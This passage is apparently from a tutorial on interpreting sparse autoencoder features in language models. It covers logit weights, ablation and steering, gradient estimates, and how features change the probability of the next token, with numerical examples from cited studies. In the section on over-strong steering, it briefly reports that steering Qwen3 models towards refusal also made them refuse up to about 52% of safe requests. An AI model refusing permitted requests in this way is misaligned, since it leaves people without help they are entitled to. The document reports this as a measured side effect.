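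The pattern over depth is more robust, since the ranking of the layers hardly changed with the cutoffs (correlations of at least 0.95). In both Gemma models, the share of features with coherent promoted tokens is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama it starts near zero and rises to over 50% in the last layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found something similar for features specific to one language, which promoted generic tokens or a mixture of languages in shallow layers and coherent vocabulary from the right language in deeper layers.

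Gemma and Llama probably differ because Gemma uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, while Llama uses separate ones. The encoder and decoder vectors of Gemma's features are also fairly similar. An early-layer feature that activates on the word "cold" will therefore tend to have "cold" among its promoted tokens, whether or not the model uses the feature to predict that word. With separate matrices, Llama's early features can match input tokens without promoting them. For an early layer of a model like Gemma, a readable list of promoted tokens may reflect what the feature responds to more than its output.

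Liu and Deng checked their tests against a language model, Llama-3-70B, which they used to classify whether five promoted or input tokens shared one meaning. Its agreement with the tests was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the comparison included only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, so it left out the borderline cases.

### Do the promoted tokens depend on the feature?

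A second check used ablation, which sets a feature's activation to zero and reruns the rest of the model. Liu and Deng drew 100 features with coherent lists from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. They took the text that activated each feature most strongly, cut it off at the token where the activation was highest, and measured how much the ablation changed the logit of the feature's most promoted token. As a control, they ablated another feature at the same position, one that had failed all three tests and whose direction had nearly the same length. They found a suitable control for between 51 and 99 of the 100 features in each layer.

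The feature with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect for these features ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The effect was smallest in the middle of Gemma and largest near its end. In layer 5 of Gemma, the median was 1.4 logits for the features and 0.04 for the controls. So at least some early features affect the tokens on their lists, even though about 37 layers follow.

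The experiment's design partly explains the size of this gap. Liu and Deng ablated each coherent feature where it was most active, while the control only had to be active. They matched the lengths of the directions but not the activations. They also measured both effects on the coherent feature's own top token, which there was no particular reason to expect the control to change, and they ignored the sign of the change. The experiment is good evidence that ablating these features affects the tokens on their lists, but weaker evidence that features without readable lists have little effect on the output.

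Comparing the change in the whole probability distribution is fairer, because it doesn't favour either feature's tokens. Liu and Deng measured this change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The medians were between 0.02 and 0.38 for the features with coherent lists and at most 0.005 for the controls. The difference in activation may explain part of that gap.

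### Features that suppress tokens

All three of Liu and Deng's tests use only the most promoted tokens, so a feature that mainly makes certain tokens less likely could fail them. For such a feature, the readable list is the most suppressed tokens. We should also expect some features to have readable lists at both ends. If a feature splits the vocabulary into two groups, for instance by raising tokens that begin with a space relative to those that don't, we can equally describe it as promoting one group or suppressing the other.

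In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for features that promote or suppress tokens with the same first letter. For each feature in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they took the 100 most promoted and 100 most suppressed tokens, and kept the feature if at least 90 tokens in either set began with the same character. They found 114 such features. One is active on 16% of all tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens in one set begin with R, including "RI", "rb" and "ri". Others are narrower, such as one for tokens that begin with "br".

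These features are simple to describe, but the language model in Liu and Deng's check would have rejected most of their token lists, because its instructions said that tokens which share a few letters but differ in meaning are not coherent. Whether a list counts as readable depends on which patterns we look for.

Sun and colleagues also found that features active on many tokens often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to describe movement both ways along a line. If two directions are exact opposites, their logit weights differ only in sign, so the tokens one feature promotes most are those the other suppresses most. Reading the two features' lists of promoted tokens together may be more informative than interpreting each feature alone.

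### Features that steer attention

Some features have their main effect on which positions the next layer reads from. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position and its own, and gives most weight to the positions where the two match best. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature direction by the head's query and key matrices to get a query vector q_i and a key vector k_i for feature i. The match between features i and j in that head is

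s_ij = q_i · k_j / √n

where n is the number of entries in each vector. A softmax over all features j then simulates how feature i would divide its attention.

They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten best matches received more than 95% of its attention. Query specialists make up 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. They also looked for key hubs, which are features that receive on average more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to them most. Key hubs make up 6% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 1% in Llama-3.1-8B.

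The simulation is artificial because it makes each feature compete with all 16,384 or more features in the SAE, when only a small fraction are active in a real text. But ablation supported the predictions. Removing a query specialist changed the chosen head's attention pattern more than removing a matched control in 93% to 100% of pairs, and removing a key hub did so in 88% to 98%.

In Gemma, features with coherent promoted tokens tend to have lower attention scores than other features, though the two groups overlap a lot. A feature that influences where an attention head attends can still change the next token, but only through the information the head then moves from other positions, which varies from text to text.

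### Features that are active on most tokens

Token lists are also often unhelpful for features with very high densities. Sun and colleagues studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. They are unlikely to be accidents of SAE training, because when the researchers removed these features' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no such features.

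Some dense features lie largely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so their logit weights are all close to zero. In layer 25, such features make up about 0.4% of all features but 40% of the dense ones. The tokens they promote most are typically "under-trained" ones, which appeared rarely or never in the training data. These tokens, the kind that Bricken and colleagues left out of their histograms, don't show what the feature does.

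A feature of this kind can still affect the prediction through the normalisation. In the earlier example, the four tokens had logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0. If a feature adds a large amount in a direction that the unembedding ignores completely, and so doubles r(x), its logit weights are all zero but every logit is halved. This makes the model less certain without favouring any token. The probability of "sat" falls from 81% to 55%, the full stop rises from 11% to 20%, and the other two rise from 4% to 12% each.

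Sun and colleagues found evidence for this mechanism in one pair of features, whose combined activation closely follows the entropy of the model's prediction. Removing the pair lowered the entropy, but by much less when they held the normalisation scale fixed. Other features in the same directions had little effect on entropy, and their purpose is unknown.

Dense features in the middle layers can also lack a readable list because their subject seems to change from text to text. One pair of opposite features appeared to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and had a language model judge which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. For 11 pairs, the answer was unclear in at most 5% of cases when the examples came from the same context, but in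 53% to 80% when they came from other contexts. The features may mark whichever topic is active, though they could also stand for a general property that is hard to put into words. Their logit weights are the same in every text, so the promoted tokens could not show a changing subject. More than half of the dense features that Sun and colleagues examined remain unexplained.

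## What changes when the feature is switched off or turned up?

Logit weights predict a feature's effect from matrices alone. To measure the effect, we change the feature's activation on a real text and rerun the rest of the model. Ablation sets the activation to zero. Steering raises it or adds the feature direction to the model's activations. In both cases, the measured effect is the difference between the original run and the changed run.

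### Removing a feature without removing anything else

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, so the procedure has to keep the SAE's error out of the comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sets out a way to do this:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and record the vector x.
2. Encode x into feature activations and decode them into the reconstruction x̂.
3. Compute the error e = x − x̂ and hold it fixed.
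4. Set the activation of feature i to zero, decode again and add e back.
5. Run the later layers on the new vector and compare the logits with those of the original run.

Since x = x̂ + e, the vector in step 4 is exactly x − f_i d_i, so the two runs differ only in the feature's contribution.

The feature in the earlier example has encoder row (1, 1), bias −2 and direction (0, 1), so its activation at x = (2, 1) is 1. Suppose the whole SAE reconstructs x as (1.8, 1.1), leaving an error e = (0.2, −0.1), and a token's logit is three times the first entry plus the second.

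| Vector passed to the later layers | Value | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 7 |
| Original without the feature | (2, 0) | 6 |
| Reconstruction | (1.8, 1.1) | 6.5 |
| Reconstruction without the feature | (1.8, 0.1) | 5.5 |

The feature adds 1 to the logit, whether we compare the first two rows, which both include the SAE error, or the last two, which both leave it out. But if we compare the original with the ablated reconstruction, the logit falls by 1.5, and 0.5 of that is SAE error. By that comparison, a feature with no effect would seem to contribute 0.5.

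In real models, the reconstruction error can easily affect the loss more than a single feature does. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of the small model Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, perplexity (e to the power of the average loss) rose from 25 to 40. This is a 0.47 increase in loss with no feature removed.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use the reconstruction in both runs for the main analysis in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. This comparison is also fair, but it measures what the feature does in a model that is already running on slightly wrong activations. Because the model's later layers are not linear, the result can differ from the one you get by adding the error back.

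We also have to decide where to remove the feature. Bricken and colleagues subtract it at every token of the text. In their one-layer model, attention comes before the MLP layer, so removing a feature at one token affects only the prediction made at that token. In a deeper model, later attention layers can carry the effect to other positions, so removing the feature everywhere can change the last prediction differently than removing it only at the last token.

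Ablation can also replace a feature's activation with a value other than zero. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also uses mean-ablation, which sets the activation to its average. For a sparse feature, this turns the feature slightly on at every token where it was off.

### The apostrophe feature

Removing Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe feature mainly lowers the logit of "s". This feature was one of the first that researchers studied in this way. It also activates weakly on other punctuation.

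The logits of about 12,000 tokens fell, but Cunningham and colleagues plotted only the drops larger than 0.1, so the feature's effect looks more concentrated than it was. Focusing on the largest drops makes sense, because many small drops of similar size would hardly change the probabilities.

They also removed only as much of the vector x as was needed to bring the feature's activation to zero. Their SAE uses the same unit vector d to detect a feature and to represent it, so the activation is d · x + b when that is positive. If d · x is 3 and the bias b is −2, the activation is 1. Subtracting 1 × d from x brings the activation to zero and leaves 2 units of x along d. Removing all 3 units would also remove what other features with similar directions had contributed.

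### Turning a feature up

Ablation can only test a feature where it is already on. Steering can turn the feature on in text where it would normally be off, to test whether it is enough to produce an effect.

Bricken and colleagues gave their one-layer model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, which it would normally continue with more numbers. When they held the Arabic feature A/1/3450 at its highest observed activation, the model wrote Arabic text instead. Nothing in the prompt suggested Arabic, so this is good evidence that the feature itself promotes it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) cites a similar result in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, where turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model talk about the bridge.

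There are two common ways to steer. Holding feature i at a target activation t replaces x with x + (t − f_i) d_i, so the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was. The other way adds the same amount everywhere:

x_steered = x + c d

where d has length one and c is the steering strength.

The same steering strength can be a much larger change, relative to the residual stream vector, in one model than in another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured the vector's average length at the steered layer as about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A strength of 10 is therefore over a quarter of the vector's length in Llama but less than 1% of it in Qwen. Because of this difference, the study set a separate range of strengths for each model, up to 1,000 in Qwen and 10 in Llama.

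Features within one SAE also need different steering strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) defines a feature's steerability as the smallest strength that improves a chosen behaviour by a fixed amount. In its example, a feature whose direction has many close neighbours in the SAE reached the threshold for refusing requests at a much lower strength than an isolated one. If we tested both features only at a low strength, we might wrongly conclude that the isolated feature does nothing.

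### When the push is too large

A strong enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so turning the strength up until something happens is a poor test of what a feature does. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered two Qwen3 models towards refusing unsafe requests. The refusal rate rose with strength, peaked at a setting of about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell almost to zero, which the study attributes to strong steering disrupting the model's reasoning. Someone who tried only a high setting would have missed the feature's effect on refusal.

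Even below the peak, steering also made the models refuse more of the safe requests, up to about 52% of them for the larger model on one test set. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that steering models more strongly towards particular types of question produced more questions of the intended type, but beyond some point their fluency and format got worse. A steering result is therefore easier to interpret if it includes the effect at each strength tested, along with a measure of text quality.

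Normalisation explains part of the damage. The model divides x + c d by its size before using it, so as c grows, the result approaches d divided by the size of d, whatever x was. At very high strengths, the text therefore has little effect on what the model predicts.

This can happen sooner than the average length suggests. In the Qwen model of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the average of 1,577 came from prompt tokens. For tokens the model wrote, the average was only about 840, so a push of 1,000 was longer than the average vector it was added to. The steered vectors were 1.57 times their original length, compared with the 1.18 calculated from the prompt average.

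The same study used random directions as a control, adding up to 50 of them at the same strength. If random directions change the text as much as the feature does, the change is weak evidence about the feature. Ablation is less prone to this problem because it doesn't require choosing a strength and removes only what the SAE attributes to the feature. It can still produce a combination of activations that the model would never reach on real text.

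### Estimating many ablations at once

Each ablation requires rerunning the later layers, and there may be many features to test. In one experiment, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gave a nonzero score to between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example. With this many features, researchers usually estimate the effects from a gradient.

Choose an output to measure, such as the logit of "s", and call it m. The gradient g lists how fast m changes with each entry of x. Ablation changes x by −f_i d_i, so a straight-line estimate of its effect is the edit times the gradient:

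estimated change in m = (−f_i d_i) · g

One forward pass gives the activations, and one backward pass gives g at every position and layer. After that, each feature requires only a dot product. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* averages this product over texts and uses the average to check scores that rely on correlations.

The estimate is accurate if m changes at a constant rate as the activation falls to zero. Suppose instead that a feature affects m only through a later neuron, which adds ReLU(2f − 3) directly to m.

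| Change in activation | Estimated change in m | Real change in m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 to 0 | −4 | −1 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | +5 |

The estimate is exact for a small reduction, four times too large for a full ablation, and completely misses the effect of steering when the neuron is initially inactive.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found a similar pattern when it predicted how removing a feature changes the features of the next layer's TopK SAE. Most ablations changed which features were active in that SAE, and the features that entered or left the active set accounted for most of the total change. A standard graph of linear effects had an error of 0.842, compared with 0.050 for a graph that allowed features to enter and leave. When the study reduced activations by only 10%, few features entered or left, and both graphs were accurate.

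Some of that error comes from the abrupt cutoff in the second SAE, so estimates for a logit may be more accurate. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* also tested two corrections to the gradient estimate. Both predicted output changes better but took more compute. A reasonable compromise is to use gradients to find promising features, then ablate them.

### Does removing a word's feature affect that word?

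*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular", so there is little doubt about which token the effect should involve.

For the ablations, they chose features whose direction was close to one token's embedding and clearly further from every other token's. They ran each model on 4,096 texts of 128 tokens, subtracted the feature wherever it was active, and averaged the change in its token's logit. As controls, they used other features from the same SAE whose average activations were within a factor of two of the ablated feature's, and measured their effect on the same token's logit at the same positions.

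The tests covered 208 layers, counting a layer twice when two families of SAEs covered the same model. In 178 of them, removing the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls did, after correction for multiple tests.

| Model | SAE family | Significant layers | Median change, single-token features | Median change, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 |
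| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.00120 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 |

The effects are consistent but mostly tiny. If no other logit changes, a fall of 0.0024 in a token's logit lowers its odds by about 0.2%. The typical effect is substantial only in Llama-3.1-8B, where it is about 31%. Cho and colleagues call the features causally necessary, which for most of them means only that the effect is distinguishable from zero.

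The experiment also measured the logit of a token that seldom comes next. When a feature for "triangle" is on, the model has usually just read "triangle", but the test measures the logit of "triangle" as the next token. A feature could be important for predicting the tokens that follow "triangle" and still have little effect on this logit. Scoring the change against the actual next token would be a different test.

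Cho and colleagues found an average drop of only 0.012 in layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, while Liu and Deng's ablations had a median effect of 1.4 logits. The results probably differ partly because Liu and Deng measured each feature's most promoted token where the feature was most active, while Cho and colleagues averaged over all the positions where a feature was active. An ablation result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which positions and tokens were measured.

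The choice of features may also have guaranteed the result. In models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, subtracting a direction close to a token's embedding tends to lower that token's logit whatever the feature does. To check this, Cho and colleagues looked for controls whose directions were equally close to the token's embedding, but found few. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect than the closest available controls in eight of nine layers. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, though, those controls lowered the logit by an average of 1.32, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features, so much of the effect there may come from closeness to the token's embedding.

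In Gemma-2-2B, removing features from later layers lowered the final logit more. The average drop in the last quarter of the layers was 13 times that in the first quarter for GemmaScope and 30 times for BatchTopK. Removing early features had a larger effect on the logits obtained by applying the unembedding to the layers in between, though early layers also have more layers after them to affect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect on the final logit did not grow with depth. The average drop was largest in layer 1, at 1.83, and was only 0.11 by layer 30.

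### Does a feature have the same effect in every text?

Removing a feature can shift the logits in different directions in different texts, and an average over texts can hide this. Logit weights can't show the variation either, because they are the same in every text. Hoang and colleagues therefore developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), which removes one feature in up to 64 texts and compares the resulting changes in all the logits.

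FEGA first scales each set of logit changes to length one, so that only its direction matters, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, removing a feature might change the logits in three texts by (−2, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first two changes have similarity 1, and each has similarity 0 with the third, so the average is 1/3. An average near 1 means the feature pushes the logits in about the same direction across the texts. If the average is low, FEGA tests for other patterns, such as two opposite directions, a few clusters, or changes that mostly lie within a space of a few dimensions.

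Hoang and colleagues expected the effect of switching a feature off or turning it up to depend on the feature's role. Value-like features carry fixed information. For example, a feature for Paris would be relevant whether a text asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations. Pointer-like features support an operation whose content comes from the text. A copying feature might be active whenever the model has to repeat an earlier word, but that word could be "apple" in one text and "car" in another, so the feature has to make different tokens more likely in each.

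They looked for value-like and pointer-like features in three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. They counted a feature as value-like if it could change the model's answer about which country a city is in, for example from France to Japan, without changing its answers to other questions about the city. Pointer-like features were active on at least 90% of examples in tasks such as copying from a string of random words, applying made-up rules and translating words. The table adds up the results for the three SAEs, leaving out value-like features with fewer than eight measurable effects.

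| Pattern of effects across texts | Value-like features | Pointer-like features |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Two opposite directions, or a few clusters | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Mostly within a few dimensions | 2,032 (19%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| No clear pattern | 8,549 (80%) | 233 (97%) |

A single consistent direction was rare for both value-like and pointer-like features. The value-like features more often had some structure, but nearly always across several directions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might favour "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another, depending on the grammar and phrasing of the prompt. If pointer-like features do act as pointers, we would expect their effects to be scattered.

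FEGA may exaggerate the scatter. It includes every change larger than a trillionth and then scales them, so a negligible change counts as much as a large one. Rounding errors and other noise could therefore make a feature with one strong, consistent effect look inconsistent. The labels also depend on cutoffs, and all the evidence comes from one layer of one model. But unless these problems account for nearly all the variation, adding one fixed direction will rarely have the same effect in every text, even if the feature's label is accurate.

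### When later layers compensate

A feature can contribute a lot even when ablating it has a small effect. Suppose a feature directly adds 2 to the logit of "s", and a later attention head adds 1.5 to the same logit whenever the residual stream does not already favour "s". Removing the feature takes away 2 but causes the head to add 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5.

We can check whether later layers responded to the removal by comparing the measured change with the direct effect, which is the activation times the logit weight with the normalisation held fixed. Here the direct effect of removal is −2 and the measured effect is −0.5, so the later layers must have contributed +1.5. We can also remove the feature while holding the outputs of later layers at their original values, as Sun and colleagues did with the normalisation scale. Neither method shows why the later layers responded. They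 may have been replacing the missing information, or the feature may normally cause them to counteract its effect.

Cho and colleagues report a measure called recovery, which checks whether the rank of a feature's token stays within twice its previous value after the feature is removed. They computed the rank by applying the unembedding directly at the layer where they removed the feature. No later layer had run by then, so a stable rank can only reflect what was left in the vector, not compensation by later layers. The share of features that passed was 98% for Llama-3.1-8B and between 62% and 71% for the two Gemma-2 models. Cho and colleagues take high recovery to mean that other features support the same token. However, Llama-3.1-8B also had the largest typical drop in the final logit, so a token can keep its rank even when removing the feature matters.

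### When another feature does the same job

Duplicate features can seem unnecessary when switched off one at a time, even if removing both changes the output. Suppose two features each have an activation of 1.5, and a later neuron adds 2 to a logit if their sum is above 1. Removing either feature leaves a sum of 1.5, so the logit stays the same. Removing both lowers it by 2.

The number of features that carry the same information depends partly on the SAE. Cho and colleagues compared TopK SAEs of the same width for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. Removing a single-token feature lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.152 when the SAE kept 25 features per token, but by only 0.036 when it kept 100. The language model was the same, so the SAE that kept 100 had probably spread the same information over more features. SAEs that used a threshold instead of a fixed number of features showed no such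 trend.

The measured effect of removing a token's feature can also depend on the SAE. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with the GemmaScope SAE and by 2.72 with the BatchTopK one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies a vision model, allows for this by comparing a feature from one SAE with both its single best match in another and combinations of several features from that other SAE. When an ablation has little effect, this SAE's feature is dispensable, but the model may still need the information.

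Removing related features together gives a better idea of their importance. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the model has to learn from examples which word goes with a particular pair of words. When they removed nine pointer-like features of the TopK SAE at the final position and added the SAE's error back, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar frequencies and strengths left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The nine pointer-like features clearly matter as a group, although some of them may contribute nothing.

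In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such groups by linking features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B whose activations rose and fell together. When the prompt asked for the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After they removed the group for China, the top three answers were "Madrid", "Warsaw" and "Rome", which are capitals of other countries. When the prompt asked for China's language and they removed the China group and turned up the one for Nigeria, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%.

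Swaps of this kind worked 96% of the time for facts about countries, but only 48% for tasks such as giving a verb's past tense or its opposite. Deng and colleagues passed the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers without adding back the reconstruction error, so this error may have caused some of the changes in probability. But it seems unlikely to turn an answer about China into the right answer for Nigeria.

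## Does the feature make the correct next token more likely?

Removing a feature can change the logits of thousands of tokens, but the model's loss at each position depends only on the probability of the token that really comes next. We can therefore check, position by position, whether a feature made that token more or less likely:

1. Run the model on a text and record the log-probability of the actual next token at each position.
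2. Remove the feature, run the model again and record the new log-probabilities.
3. Subtract the second value from the first. If the difference is positive, the feature helped at that position. If it is negative, the feature hurt.

With natural logarithms, the difference is measured in nats, and a difference of 0.69 nats means the feature doubles the probability. Because the loss is minus the log-probability, the average difference is how much the feature lowers the average loss. This average depends heavily on which positions it includes. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000, and lowers the loss by 0.5 nats there, lowers the average loss over the whole corpus by only 0.00005 nats. For a single feature, the average over its active tokens is usually more informative.

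The dashboards of Bricken and colleagues underline a token in one colour if the feature made it more likely and in another if the feature made it less likely. In their one-layer model, each underline comes from the feature's activation on the previous token. For example, turning off the DNA feature at the punctuation in "5'-TCT" makes the letters that follow less likely.

### A higher logit but a lower probability

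Let p_t be the probability of token t without the feature, w_t its logit weight, a the feature's activation and c the actual next token. (To keep the formula short, a includes the division by the normalisation scale.) The feature adds a·w_t to each logit. The softmax therefore multiplies each p_t by exp(a·w_t) and divides by the new total, which gives the correct token the probability

q_c = p_c exp(a·w_c) / Σ p_t exp(a·w_t)

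Taking logarithms gives the change due to the feature:

log q_c − log p_c = a·w_c − log Σ p_t exp(a·w_t)

The first term is the rise in the correct token's logit. The second accounts for the feature's effect on the other logits. The formula is exact if the feature's only effect is to add a·w_t to each token's logit. In a deeper model, it stays exact if we replace a·w_t with the measured change in each logit.

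The table shows a feature with an activation of 1 that raises the correct token's logit but raises a competitor's logit more.

| Next token | Probability without the feature | Logit weight | Probability with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 0.30 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Competitor | 0.50 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Third token | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 |

The sum is 0.3e + 0.5e³ + 0.2 = 11.06, and its logarithm is 2.40. The correct token's log-probability therefore changes by 1 − 2.40 = −1.40 nats.

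The result can also depend on how active the feature is. A very small activation makes the correct token more likely if w_c is above the average weight, counting each token in proportion to its probability. As the activation grows, the correct token needs a weight closer to the highest one to become more likely. If the correct token in the table had a weight of 2.5, an activation of 0.1 would raise its probability from 30% to 30.6%, but an activation of 1 would lower it to 26%.

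Bricken and colleagues also used a score that takes less compute, a·w_c, which leaves out the second term. They computed it at a random sample of positions to compare features between their two copies of the language model. Features that were active on the same tokens generally had similar scores, so they were useful for predicting the same tokens. This score works well when most of the probability is on tokens with weights near zero, because the sum is then close to 1. In the table, it wrongly gives +1 to a feature that cuts the correct token's probability by three quarters.

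### Features for a script or a language

The Arabic feature A/1/3450 is active on every token of one short passage. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature, all the tokens in Arabic script became less likely and the full stop became more likely. The effects followed the same pattern but were smaller in examples where the feature was about half as active. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

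The formula shows why the feature can still be useful. Suppose that, without the feature, Arabic tokens have 60% of the probability and the full stop has 5%. The feature adds 2 to the logit of every Arabic token and nothing to the rest, so the logarithm of the sum is ln(0.6e² + 0.4) ≈ 1.58. If the next token is Arabic, the feature lowers the loss by 2 − 1.58 = 0.42 nats. If it is anything else, the feature raises the loss by 1.58 nats; the probability of a full stop, for example, falls from 5% to 1%. On average, the feature lowers the loss if more than 79% of the next tokens are Arabic.

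Later studies ran similar tests on larger models. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used translations of the same sentences into ten languages. For each language, the researchers ranked features by their average activation on that language minus their average on the others. They then removed the top two in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The loss rose much more in the target language than in others, although the increase varied widely between layers. They removed everything in x along each feature's direction, at every token, so some of the increase may come from other features with similar directions.

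In some layers, removing two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese text, the increases were roughly additive. The softmax alone can produce a larger-than-additive increase. Suppose French tokens have 95% of the probability and each feature adds 2 to the logit of every French token. Removing one feature lowers their share to 72%, which raises the loss on each French token by 0.28 nats. Removing both lowers it to 26%, which raises the loss by 1.30 nats.

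*LangFIR* repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with a stricter choice of features. Many features that were highly active on a language's text did not raise the logits of that language's tokens, and seemed to respond to punctuation, whitespace or other patterns found in any language. The study therefore excluded features that were also active on random sequences of tokens, which left fewer than five per language. Removing the top two in a layer raised the loss substantially only in the target language. The increase was generally larger in later layers. English was an exception, as its loss barely changed in most layers, possibly because many features share the information about English.

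In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting that language, while turning them up hardly changed its predictions there but could affect its predictions in other languages. We would expect this from the formula. If a language's tokens already have 95% of the probability, raising all their logits equally can lower the loss on any of them by at most about 0.05 nats (−ln 0.95), but it can raise the loss on other tokens without limit.

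### Why a useful feature often favours the wrong token

Most contexts allow several next tokens, so even a feature that improves the model's prediction as much as possible can sometimes make the correct token less likely. Suppose that A follows a context 70% of the time and B follows it 30% of the time, and that the model would give each a probability of 50% without the feature. The best possible feature would change these probabilities to 70% and 30%. This raises the log-probability of the correct token by 0.34 nats when A follows and lowers it by 0.51 nats when B does, for an average gain of 0.08 nats.

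Other parts of the model can also offset a feature's errors by making the wrong tokens unlikely. In the formula, a token with a probability of 0.0001 and a weight of 3 adds only about 0.002 to the sum at an activation of 1. A feature can therefore promote many wrong tokens and barely lower the correct token's probability, as long as other parts of the model suppress the wrong ones.

This also means the same contribution can help or hurt depending on what else is present. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* split the contributions of 50 features into the part along the activations' main direction of variation and the rest. In Pythia-70M, removing each feature's whole contribution, one feature at a time, increased loss by a total of 1.86 nats per prediction. Removing only the main-direction parts increased it by a total of 0.03, so those parts helped slightly when the rest was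 present. Removing only the rest increased it by a total of 1.96, more than removing the whole contributions, so the main-direction parts hurt when left on their own.

A third kind of feature might make the correct next token less likely most of the time because it lowers the model's confidence. The best evidence comes from "entropy neurons", which change the normalisation scale without favouring particular tokens. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares them to a temperature setting, because they change the probabilities of tokens but not their ranking. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes them as a hedge that limits large losses when the model is wrong.

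Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 99% and its second choice 1%, but the first choice is right only 90% of the time and the second is right the other 10%. A feature that changes the probabilities to 90% and 10% raises the loss by 0.10 nats when the first choice is right and lowers it by 2.30 nats when the second is right. The feature makes the correct token less likely at nine positions out of ten, but it lowers the average loss by 0.14 nats.

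The average benefit in a real model may be much smaller. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium, which lowered the entropy of its predictions by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The pair of dense features that Sun and colleagues linked to entropy may have the same effect as these neurons. If so, we should expect them to lower the probability of the correct token in many cases where the model predicts it.

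### When the benefit comes later

Some features may not help predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained two-layer models on sequences that begin with random tokens. Each later token is one of those that most often followed "A" in the random part. A feature that marks tokens preceded by "A" can't help predict the random part, but the model needs it to predict the later tokens. When the researchers stopped the loss at later positions from influencing what the model computed at earlier ones, the model could not learn the task.

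They found a similar effect in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next. The training signal from the next move did not clearly contribute to how the model represented these squares, but the signal from later moves did.

If we measured only the effect on the next token, we would count such features as useless. In a model with several layers, we should also record how removing a feature at one position changes the log-probabilities of later tokens.

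### Three meanings of "incorrect"

In the helped-or-hurt check, the correct token is whatever comes next in the text, even if it makes the statement false. If a forum post says "The capital of Australia is Sydney", then "Sydney" is the correct token. A feature that lowers the probability of "Sydney" by raising that of "Canberra" hurts, although it would help if we were scoring the truth of the answer.

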